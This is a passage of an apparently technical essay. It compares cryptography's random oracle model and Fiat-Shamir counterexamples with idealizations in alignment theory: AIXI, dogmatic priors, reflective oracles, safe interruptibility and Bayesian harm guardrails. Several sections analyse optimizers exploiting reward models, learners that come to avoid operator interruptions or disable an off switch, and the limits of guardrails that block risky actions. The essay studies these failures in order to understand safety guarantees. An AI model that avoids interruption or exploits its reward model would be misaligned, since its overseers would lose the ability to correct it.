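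Unlike the 2003 counterexample, which used a protocol designed to fail under the transform, this one uses a protocol that people had adopted for ordinary reasons, and only the program is contrived. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the new situations "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and did not expect the result to lead to practical attacks, but he thought it rules out any general proof that the transform is secure. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that people were unlikely to choose programs containing the malicious one, since others would probably be more efficient. In the near term, he worried more about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software.

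Others were more alarmed. Canetti pointed out that programmers often adapt code to new operating systems and complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believed that attackers could easily use the method to steal money. Their concern is strongest for systems that accept programs from strangers. It does not apply to Schnorr or RSA signatures, where the attacker chooses only a message, which the signer never runs. Koblitz and Menezes's 2015 conclusion still holds for such signatures.

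According to Quanta Magazine, the collaboration began after the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a widely used cryptocurrency, asked Rothblum to review an announcement. The foundation planned to offer a reward for attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs that use a hash function called Poseidon. Rothblum objected that the wording was too loose, because cryptographers had long known of contrived protocols that fail with every hash function. The foundation's cryptographers had not heard of this work. Goldreich had feared this kind of gap between what theorists know about the model and what its users believe.

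The researchers warned Polyhedra, the company that offers the system, before publishing. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on a change they had suggested, and about a month later Yogev and Gal Arnon found another fix. The malicious program has to contain the hash function, so both fixes require the program under test to be less complex than the hash function, which means it cannot contain it. Rothblum cautioned that stopping this attack does not rule out others.

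Some applications cannot easily meet the requirement. In a recursive proof, the prover proves that a program accepted an earlier Fiat–Shamir proof. To check that earlier proof, the program has to compute the hash function used in it. This arrangement cannot be described in the random oracle model, because no program can contain a random oracle. Proofs in the model therefore give no assurance about recursive schemes of this kind.

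Recent proofs of GKR's security also cover only the interactive protocol, not its Fiat–Shamir version. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) studies circuits that check updates to a database summarized by a single hash value. If the prover's data do not justify the update, the verifier accepts with probability at most (s_out + Σ(8s_i + 1))/|F|. Here |F| is the number of elements in the number system, the circuit has 2^(s_out) outputs, and layer i reads 2^(s_i) wires. For 1,024 outputs and 20 layers that each read about a million wires, the numerator is 3,230. Kim's larger number system has almost 2^124 elements, so the bound is about 2^−112.

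A scheme can also fail for reasons unrelated to random oracles. The July 2026 break of HAWK, a signature scheme, exploited algebraic structure.

### Isolating the property that a proof needs

Goldreich's question about which property of the random oracle a proof uses has an answer in some cases. For Fiat–Shamir, the property is often correlation intractability. It concerns relations between inputs and outputs that nobody could feasibly satisfy with a random oracle, such as "the output equals the input". A family of hash functions is correlation intractable for such a relation if nobody can feasibly find an input that satisfies it, even when given the function's seed. The 1998 paper showed that no family that accepts inputs as long as its seeds has this property for every such relation at once.

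A proof may need correlation intractability for only one relation. Kobbi Nissim found a simple family of hash functions that works whenever a fast program can recognize the relation. The seed is a list of random strings s_1, …, s_t, each as long as an output. The hash of x is the first string on the list that does not satisfy the relation with x. This fails only if every string on the list satisfies the relation with x.

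If at most half of all outputs are bad for any given input, the whole list is bad for a given input x with probability at most 2^−t. For 256-bit inputs and t = 384, the probability that the whole list is bad for at least one input is at most 2^256 · 2^−384, or 2^−128. With 256-bit outputs, the seed is 12 kilobytes. This guarantee relies on no random oracle or hardness assumption.

This approach applies to Fiat–Shamir when a cheater trying to prove a false statement can answer only a few of the possible challenges after each first message. In the earlier proofs with one-bit challenges, a cheater can prepare for either challenge but not both. With 256 copies in parallel, the cheater can therefore answer at most one string of 256 challenges, b(a), for each first message a. To succeed, the cheater must find an a whose hash is b(a). The transformed proof is secure if the hash function is correlation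 intractable for the relation between a and b(a).

Nissim's function has to test whether a challenge is bad, and for most interesting protocols nobody can do this quickly from the first message, because that message hides the cheater's preparations. Cryptographers have solved this problem for some protocols with lattice assumptions, such as the assumption that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when their right-hand sides contain small random errors. In these protocols, someone with a secret trapdoor could compute b(a), but only the security proof uses the trapdoor. The hash function is then an ordinary program, and the proof rests on a standard hardness assumption.

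Correlation intractability does not extend easily. A function may have it for short inputs but lose it when a designer runs several independent copies side by side and joins the outputs, because the combined input may be long enough to hold one copy's whole seed. Nissim also found a relation across several inputs and outputs that a fast program can recognize but that no family of functions avoids.

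Barak, Lindell and Vadhan's stronger conjecture is that a single hash function works for every three-message proof secure against unlimited cheaters. Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, in *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?*, showed that the usual method cannot prove this. That method uses a reduction that treats the attacker as a black box and starts from an assumption of the form "no efficient player wins this game", which covers nearly every standard assumption in cryptography. Their argument uses an imaginary attacker with unlimited computing power that breaks the hash function, and an efficient simulator that no reduction can distinguish from it. A reduction that wins the game using the attacker would therefore also win using the simulator. The reduction and simulator together would then be an efficient player that wins the game, so the assumption would be false.

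Bitansky and colleagues stressed that this does not refute the conjecture, which they considered highly believable. A proof would need a new kind of assumption or a reduction that uses the attacker's internal workings. They found a similar barrier for many individual protocols with short challenges, under somewhat narrower conditions. That barrier does not rule out proofs for protocols outside that class.

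Sometimes only one part of a result needs the oracle. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) studies how a company could publish a model with a certificate that any user can check against their own data. The learning algorithm asks k questions about the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Finding good answers takes roughly √k data points, while checking a list of answers takes about log k, ignoring the required accuracy and some smaller factors. If the algorithm uses no randomness, the guarantee holds without a random oracle. If it uses randomness, a dishonest company could choose random numbers that favour it, so the construction takes them from a hash function, which the proof treats as a random oracle. The guarantee then covers only algorithms that draw fresh randomness a fixed number of times, because the loss in security grows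 exponentially with that number.

### Building a large oracle from a small one

Another response is to idealize only part of the hash function. Functions such as SHA-256 process a long message in blocks, applying a small compression function to each block and the result so far. One can treat only the compression function as ideal and ask whether the whole hash function then behaves like a random oracle.

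It isn't enough for the outputs to look random, because the attacker can also query the compression function directly. Maurer, Renner and Holenstein, who found the simpler version of the 1998 counterexample, defined a stronger requirement called indifferentiability, which compares two situations. In one, the attacker can query the hash construction and the ideal compression function inside it. In the other, the attacker can query a true random oracle and a simulator, an efficient program that answers in place of the compression function and may consult the oracle. The construction is indifferentiable from a random oracle if some simulator leaves the attacker only a negligible chance of telling the two situations apart.

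This gives a composition theorem. Suppose an attacker breaks a scheme that uses the hash construction. Combined with the simulator, that attacker can attack the same scheme with a true random oracle. If nobody can distinguish the two situations with an advantage greater than ε, the combined attacker's success probability is at most ε lower than the original attacker's. So if attackers can break a scheme with probability at most δ in the random oracle model, they can break it with probability at most δ + ε when it uses the construction, and the security guarantee degrades gracefully.

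The theorem still assumes an ideal compression function. A real compression function has a short public description, so the 1998 counterexample applies again when a designer substitutes it for the ideal one. The theorem does rule out a flaw in how the construction joins the blocks, such as the pattern Bellare and Rogaway noticed in MD5.

The composition theorem also assumes a single attacker that can keep everything it learns. Suppose a customer checks that a storage company still has a file by sending a random string z and asking for the hash of the file followed by z. If the hash is a random oracle, the company cannot predict the answer without the file, so it has to keep it. If the hash processes its input block by block, the company can process the file once, save the short intermediate result, delete the file, and still compute the right answer when z arrives. Truncating the final output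 can make the construction indifferentiable from a random oracle, but it does not prevent this attack, since the company saves the full intermediate result. The theorem does not apply because the attack has two stages and the company may carry only a little data between them, while the simulator might need to remember more.

### Four tests for an idealized proof

The dispute suggests four questions to ask about a proof that relies on an idealization.

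1. Can any real object have the ideal property?
2. Does the adversary see the real object's description?
3. Are the counterexamples natural?
4. Can someone isolate the property that the proof needs and prove that a real object has it?

Real hash functions are not random, and attackers know their code. Some schemes are proved secure with a random oracle but are insecure with a real hash function. These counterexamples have become more natural since 1998, though the 2025 attack still needs a contrived program. Cryptographers have identified the property that the hash function needs and proved it for some protocols.

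These questions also apply, by analogy, to alignment theory. Some idealizations, such as unlimited computation, are ones no real system can satisfy. Better engineering will never make theorems that depend on them apply, so a new theorem about bounded systems is needed. Other idealizations are false of most systems but true of some. For example, someone who builds a small simulated world can include the true environment among a learner's hypotheses.

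The adversary's knowledge matters because it determines whether small errors stay rare. An optimizer can exploit a reward model without reading its code, because with enough scored attempts it can find the one overrated option in a million. When a learner's prior omits the truth, there may be no adversary searching for the resulting errors. A theorist who assumed a cryptographic attacker in that case might reject a guarantee that would hold up well in practice.

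A contrived counterexample is enough to refute a general theorem, but it gives the designer of an ordinary system little reason to change that system. This is less reassuring in alignment, because a strong optimizer may itself bring about situations that its designers would have called contrived.

Isolating the needed property is the most constructive of the four. A simple example is the guarantee for an agent with imperfect estimates, whose proof requires only that the error on every option be at most ε. Engineers can then try to establish that bound for a real system.

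The analogy is weakest where the case for random oracles rests on experience. Attackers have studied public hash functions for decades, and designers moved away from MD5 after researchers published collisions in 2004. Halevi could treat survival as evidence because so many people had tried to break these functions. No learned reward model has a comparable record, and retraining produces a new model whose errors may differ. It is also harder to tell when a reward model has failed. Anyone can confirm a collision by hashing two files, but people may disagree about whether a reward model has overrated an action.

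## Unlimited computation and unlimited time

The most thoroughly studied agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence.

### Solomonoff's prior and the AIXI formula

AIXI's prior comes from a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method needs a reference machine, a universal computer that can run every hypothesis as a program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the length in bits of its shortest program on that machine. Its prior weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, so realizability holds whenever a program could generate the data.

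For prediction, the choice of reference machine matters little. Any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes a sequence's complexity K by at most a constant. If the data are a deterministic, computable sequence of bits, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of K. A different machine can therefore add only a limited number of mistakes.

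AIXI uses the same prior to choose actions. At each step k it takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. Its hypotheses are environments, and it averages their predictions into a mixture:

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

The sign ‖ means "given the actions". In the form used by Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent with a lifetime of m steps chooses, at step t, the action a_t that attains the maximum in

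max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

The bracketed term is the future reward, and ξ weights each possible future by its probability. Because ξ covers the whole history, environments that made the past percepts unlikely contribute little, which is how the formula applies Bayes' rule. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, and a different button gives a reward of 1 in each. The agent sees which room it is in before pressing a button, so the action's expected reward is 1. If the agent had to choose the button in advance, the expected reward would be only 1/2.

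With ten actions, ten percepts and 20 steps left, the formula covers 10^40 possible futures. That number is finite, but ξ is not computable, because some programs in the mixture run forever without producing a percept and no general method can identify them.

Hutter proved that AIXI earns the highest expected reward when rewards are averaged over all environments by their prior weights. He and Shane Legg later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. He also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI's forecast of its own future reward also converges to the truth as its history grows, but only for the actions it takes, and it may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

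### Priors that dictate the policy

AIXI's optimality guarantees are much weaker than they look. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter add one environment to the mixture. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from π.

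Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and give this threatening environment a prior weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.005. While the agent follows π, both make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change and the agent remains about 99% sure of the threat. It expects less than 0.01 from any departure. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never takes an action that would show the threat is false. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and the others wrongly, which does worse than guessing at random.

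The new prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Requiring the new reference machine to resemble the old one would not easily exclude this prior, because in this example the new machine needs only seven extra bits to run the old machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes enough bits to describe π, which is few for a simple policy such as "do nothing". A rule that compares machines with a standard one would also require choosing the standard, which raises the same problem.

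Leike and Hutter also built a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If the agent has two actions, left and right, the mixture contains equally weighted copies of each environment, one for every pattern of swapping the two actions over the agent's lifetime. One copy, for example, swaps them only at the first step. Left and right then lead to the same distribution of percepts at every step, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

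Prediction avoids these problems because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter regard both priors as unnatural. Like the altered signature schemes in cryptography, these priors are counterexamples to a general claim, and they do not show that an ordinary choice would fail. But the underlying weakness is more general, because an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting what it knows early, and it keeps its prior beliefs about whatever it has not explored by then.

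AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this does not help, because every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of computable environments. Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history h. Some environment reproduces h and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, since its program has to store only one history and one action. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

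AIXI is still optimal on average under its own prior, which is true by definition. Stronger guarantees hold only in restricted cases. AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because threats about later rewards cannot affect its choices. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where every state stays reachable, provided they plan further and further ahead as time passes.

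### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. AIXI's model does not represent damage to the computer that AIXI runs on.

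An obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as more data to predict and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability that the prior gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence, so the agent itself has not been proved to fail. If the prior's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 at each step, it learns every deterministic environment.

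Game theorists had met a similar difficulty in 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeatedly play a known game and update by Bayes' rule end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by switching policy. Their proof assumes that each player's prior gives some weight to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth, and it is the realizability assumption applied to an environment of other learners.

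The grain of truth condition, which requires each player to assign positive probability to the other players' actual policies, is hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed step or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so the beliefs are consistent. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider. Adding it changes their beliefs, which changes the best reply again.

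### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this loop with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a black box that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

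That freedom avoids the usual paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both rules hold.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to build a class of environments that contains the Bayesian mixture over the whole class and the best policy for that mixture. To choose between two actions worth V₁ and V₂, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 is more likely than not to output 1. If the values differ, the answer identifies the better action. If they are equal, the oracle may give either answer, which is harmless because the actions are equally good. An agent that considers this class therefore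 has a grain of truth even when its environment contains agents just like itself.

This does not make the agents play well when they have to learn the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, respectively. Either could do better by noticing the other's pattern, but their dogmatic priors lead both to expect bad consequences from changing. Leike and colleagues therefore switched to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. They proved that such agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

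In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also doubt the premise that all players consult the same reflective oracle, because many different ones exist. The random oracle model also gives everyone the same function, but that is easy to arrange because a standards body can publish SHA-256. No comparable standard exists for answers about how agents will behave. Wyeth and colleagues find it reasonable to assume a shared reflective oracle for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

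Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, place the agent inside its own hypotheses, each of which describes a universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, and two copies can rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. This coupling also makes dogmatic beliefs worse, since the agent may take merely departing from a policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues state that their agents are incomputable and also need a shared oracle, and that any practical version will probably lack a grain of truth. They leave open whether performance degrades gracefully in that case.

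### Approximation without an error bound

Some of these constructions have computable approximations, in a weak sense. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, even if there is never any indication of how close the current guess is. Even the halting problem is limit-computable, because one can guess that a program will run forever and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running, there is generally no way to tell whether the current guess is right.

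Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first k questions, runs the relevant programs for k steps, and checks the answers for contradictions. It then refines the answers and adds another question, backtracking whenever it finds no consistent extension. It backtracks only finitely often at each level, so every answer eventually settles, but at an unknown time. The Thompson-sampling agents are limit-computable for the same reason. Wyeth and Hutter note that no one has shown as good a result for exact AIXI. They also concede that the agent with a reflective oracle is still a computationally unbounded model.

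Hutter's bounded variant of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Among those with a proof that they do not overestimate their expected reward, it follows the one with the highest estimate. This gives a guarantee for a computable agent, but it needs roughly t · 2^l steps per action. For 100-bit programs, 2^l is about 10^30.

A version of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 gave up the guarantee in order to run faster. It replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols, and sampled possible futures instead of enumerating them. It learned small games such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a partly hidden Pac-Man from experience alone. This showed that the design could be scaled down, though no result proved about AIXI explains how well the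 program played.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly from Google DeepMind, describe the gap between AIXI and practice as still significant. Algorithms exist that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. Genewein and colleagues also see a link to current systems, since training a large model to predict internet text can count as a bounded approximation to universal prediction, and adding planning resembles the rest of AIXI's design. They call such arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and say that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

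The link also concerns prediction, the part of the theory that was already robust. Solomonoff's bound limits mistakes in prediction, but the failures that Leike and Hutter found arise when a predictor is used to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI handles exploration implicitly, because informative actions have high expected reward. Under a dogmatic prior, those actions do not have high expected reward, so how much a planner explores depends on the biases of its predictor.

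### Traps and the infinite future

Infinite time is a separate idealization from unlimited computation, and an agent with modest computing needs can still depend on it. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected reward and the best reward still attainable tends to zero over time. Because the comparison is only with what is still attainable, a policy can make an irreversible mistake that permanently lowers its reward and still be asymptotically optimal.

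Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step by working, or pull a lever. In one possible world the lever brings a reward of 1 per step forever, and in another it brings 0 forever. The worlds look identical until the agent pulls the lever. An agent that never pulls it earns 0.1 less than the optimum at every step in the good world, so a policy that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds must eventually pull the lever in both. In the bad world it then earns nothing, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could earn more from that point on.

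The result on convergence to equilibrium has the same flaw. If one agent's experiment ruins everybody, nobody can gain by switching policy, so the theorem is still satisfied.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because it may explore too little. Modified agents fix this by exploring more. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to Bayesian planning, has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts the future reward from each action directly, without modeling the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a fixed probability. If it has a grain of truth, which again may require a reflective oracle, then with suitable settings its shortfall from the optimal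 value eventually stays below any chosen ε. No deterministic policy achieves this for any ε below 1/4.

The agent never stops taking random actions. If it acts at random 2% of the time and chooses between working and pulling the lever, it pulls the lever with probability at least 0.01 at each step, so its chance of avoiding the lever for 1,000 steps is at most about 0.00004. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a reasonable goal when every mistake can be undone, but it is close to the opposite of a safety guarantee when some mistakes are permanent. Meulemans and colleagues list how to explore both thoroughly and safely as an open problem.

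### Logical induction

Unlimited computation is also an implicit assumption in the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian is already certain of it. A real reasoner that has not done the calculation needs some other rule for assigning it a probability.

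*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a criterion based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

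Under this condition, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, because a trader could otherwise profit from the error repeatedly. The reasoner also learns patterns among statements long before it can prove those statements, and its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

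Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion, so logical inductors are computable, unlike AIXI. But the criterion limits only the traders' running time, not the reasoner's. Each day the algorithm has to find prices that prevent a growing set of traders from profiting. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical, acknowledging that it uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds.

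The condition also doesn't constrain a system's beliefs on any particular day, so a user who knows only that a system satisfies it knows nothing about what the system believes today. A logical inductor whose prices for the first million days are replaced with nonsense is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. A useful bounded version would need to limit how much traders can earn by a given day against a reasoner with a stated running time.

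### Interruptions in the limit

Work on shutdown gives a more practical example of a guarantee that holds only in the limit. An operator who sometimes overrides a learning agent may teach it to avoid the places where it gets overridden. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though no interruptions would occur. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible in small, well-behaved environments.

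Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards r plus the highest estimate in s′, discounted for delay. A related algorithm, Sarsa, instead uses the estimate for the action the agent took in s′.

Suppose the best action in s′ is worth 10, the operator forces the agent to stop there half the time, and stopping is worth 0. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns the trip to s′ a value of 10, and Sarsa assigns it about 5. If the alternative is worth 7, the Sarsa agent learns to avoid the operator, while the Q-learner keeps going to s′.

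The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions may become more frequent over time, but only slowly enough that the agent can still do this. In a finite run the guarantee can fail. If all estimates start at 0 and the operator stops the Q-learner on each of its first thousand visits to s′, it never learns that anything there is worth 10, and it too will prefer the alternative worth 7.

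The condition also rules out irreversible steps, such as permanently disabling the off switch, because an agent cannot return infinitely often to a state it has left for good. The theorem concerns a learner that stores a separate number for each state and action, so it does not cover large neural networks, whose estimates for different states affect one another.

### Putting the machine into the definition

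An alternative is to assume limited resources from the start. In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a program as bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine performs better in the given environments. Unlike AIXI, which is the best policy when limits on computation are ignored, a bounded-optimal program is the best one that a particular computer can run.

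Accounting for computation time can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose a thorough program needs 10 seconds to find a plan worth 10, a rough one needs 1 second to find a plan worth 7, and each second of delay reduces a plan's value by 1. The thorough program scores 0 and the rough one scores 6. On a machine five times as fast, they score 8 and 6.8. Under an account of ideal planning that ignores time, the thorough program ranks first on both machines.

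A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a bounded-optimal one always exists, and its definition doesn't assume unlimited computation. But finding that program is difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program on the original machine. This allows for the inefficiencies of ordinary programming but limits the extra speed needed to make up for them. Both standards require the designer to specify the environments in advance, and a program that is optimal for the wrong environments may do very badly in the one it actually faces.

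## A prior that contains the truth

AIXI's prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, which secures realizability but requires unlimited computation. A learner that runs on a real computer can consider far fewer hypotheses, and its designers can rarely show that the true environment is among them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and proves that an AI system can then bound the risk of an action without knowing which hypothesis is true.

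### The most cautious plausible theory

The guardrail is a program that checks each action an agent proposes. It has a list of hypotheses, called theories. Each theory predicts observations and gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm, where harm is an event that either happens or doesn't. The guardrail updates the theories' weights by Bayes' rule and blocks the action if the probability of harm under a cautious but plausible theory exceeds a threshold.

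Averaging over the theories would not be safe enough. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Suppose ten members are equally credible, and the correct one puts the probability of harm at 0.9 while the others put it at zero. The average is 0.09, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate would prevent this, but one member with an implausible theory could then block any action, so the guardrail has to take each theory's plausibility into account.

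The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. If the truth has positive prior weight, its posterior weight then tends to 1, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the highest product. Once the truth has the highest posterior, any other theory the guardrail picks must give a higher probability of harm than the truth does, so the chosen theory never understates the risk.

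For example, if the truth has posterior 0.6 and gives a harm probability of 0.1, the product of the two is 0.06. A rival with posterior 0.2 and harm probability 0.5 has a larger product, 0.1, so the guardrail uses 0.5, which is too high but safe. Early on, the truth might have posterior 0.1 and harm probability 0.5, while a rival has 0.8 and 0.1. The products are then 0.05 and 0.08, so the guardrail underestimates the risk, using 0.1 when the real value is 0.5. The theorem guarantees that this stage ends but doesn't specify how long it lasts. If the truth is a fair coin and a rival gives heads a 60% probability, it typically takes about 340 tosses for the rival's posterior to fall by a factor of 1,000 relative to the truth's.

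### How far the truth can fall

An agent changes its behaviour as it learns, so its observations rarely come from one fixed distribution. The true hypothesis may then never become the most probable one. One misleading observation can favour a rival hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one from then on, so later evidence can't correct the mistake. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight w.

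The proof tracks 1/p, where p is the truth's posterior. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, the only other hypothesis is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and both start with weight 1/2, so 1/p starts at 2. After heads, 1/p rises to 2.8, and after tails it falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected value is still 2. In general, 1/p never rises in expectation, so it behaves like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, someone could buy at the start, sell at that price, and expect a profit. If 1/p never grows twentyfold, p never falls to a twentieth of the truth's prior weight, w.

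One bound on harm follows almost at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (posterior × harm probability) / (δw)

This holds because the truth is one of the theories, and its posterior is at least δw. But δw is usually tiny. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails with 1,024 theories of equal prior weight. With a failure allowance of 5%, δw is 0.05/1,024, or just under 0.00005. A theory with posterior 0.001 and harm probability 0.1 then makes the bound at least 0.0001/0.000049, or about 2, which is vacuous. Even if the learner were almost certain of one theory, that theory would have to assign a risk below about 1 in 200,000 for the bound to fall below 0.1.

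The stronger bound avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability on this list, which is always finite. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the true theory stays on the list as long as its posterior is at least α. If α is less than δw, the true theory's posterior remains at least α at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, and the guardrail then never understates the risk. The theory with posterior 0.001 now contributes 0.1 instead of 2.

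However, the 5% guarantee still requires α to be below 0.00005, so a theory can block an action even if the learner gives it only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being true.

### Bandits that explode

The test used a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the 10 arms had 10 yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list, one of 1,024 (2^10) possible lists. High rewards were also dangerous, because the bandit exploded and the episode ended if a single reward exceeded a limit set at about the average reward of the best arm. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

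Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' estimates, though at some settings the agent died more often and earned less than with the averaging guardrail. The 5% guarantee requires an α near 0. All 1,024 lists are equally probable at the start of an episode, so a guardrail with that α evaluates each arm using the list that makes it look most dangerous.

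A guardrail with access to the hidden list also let many agents die when it permitted risks of up to 0.1 per step. If every action carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be about 93%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per step.

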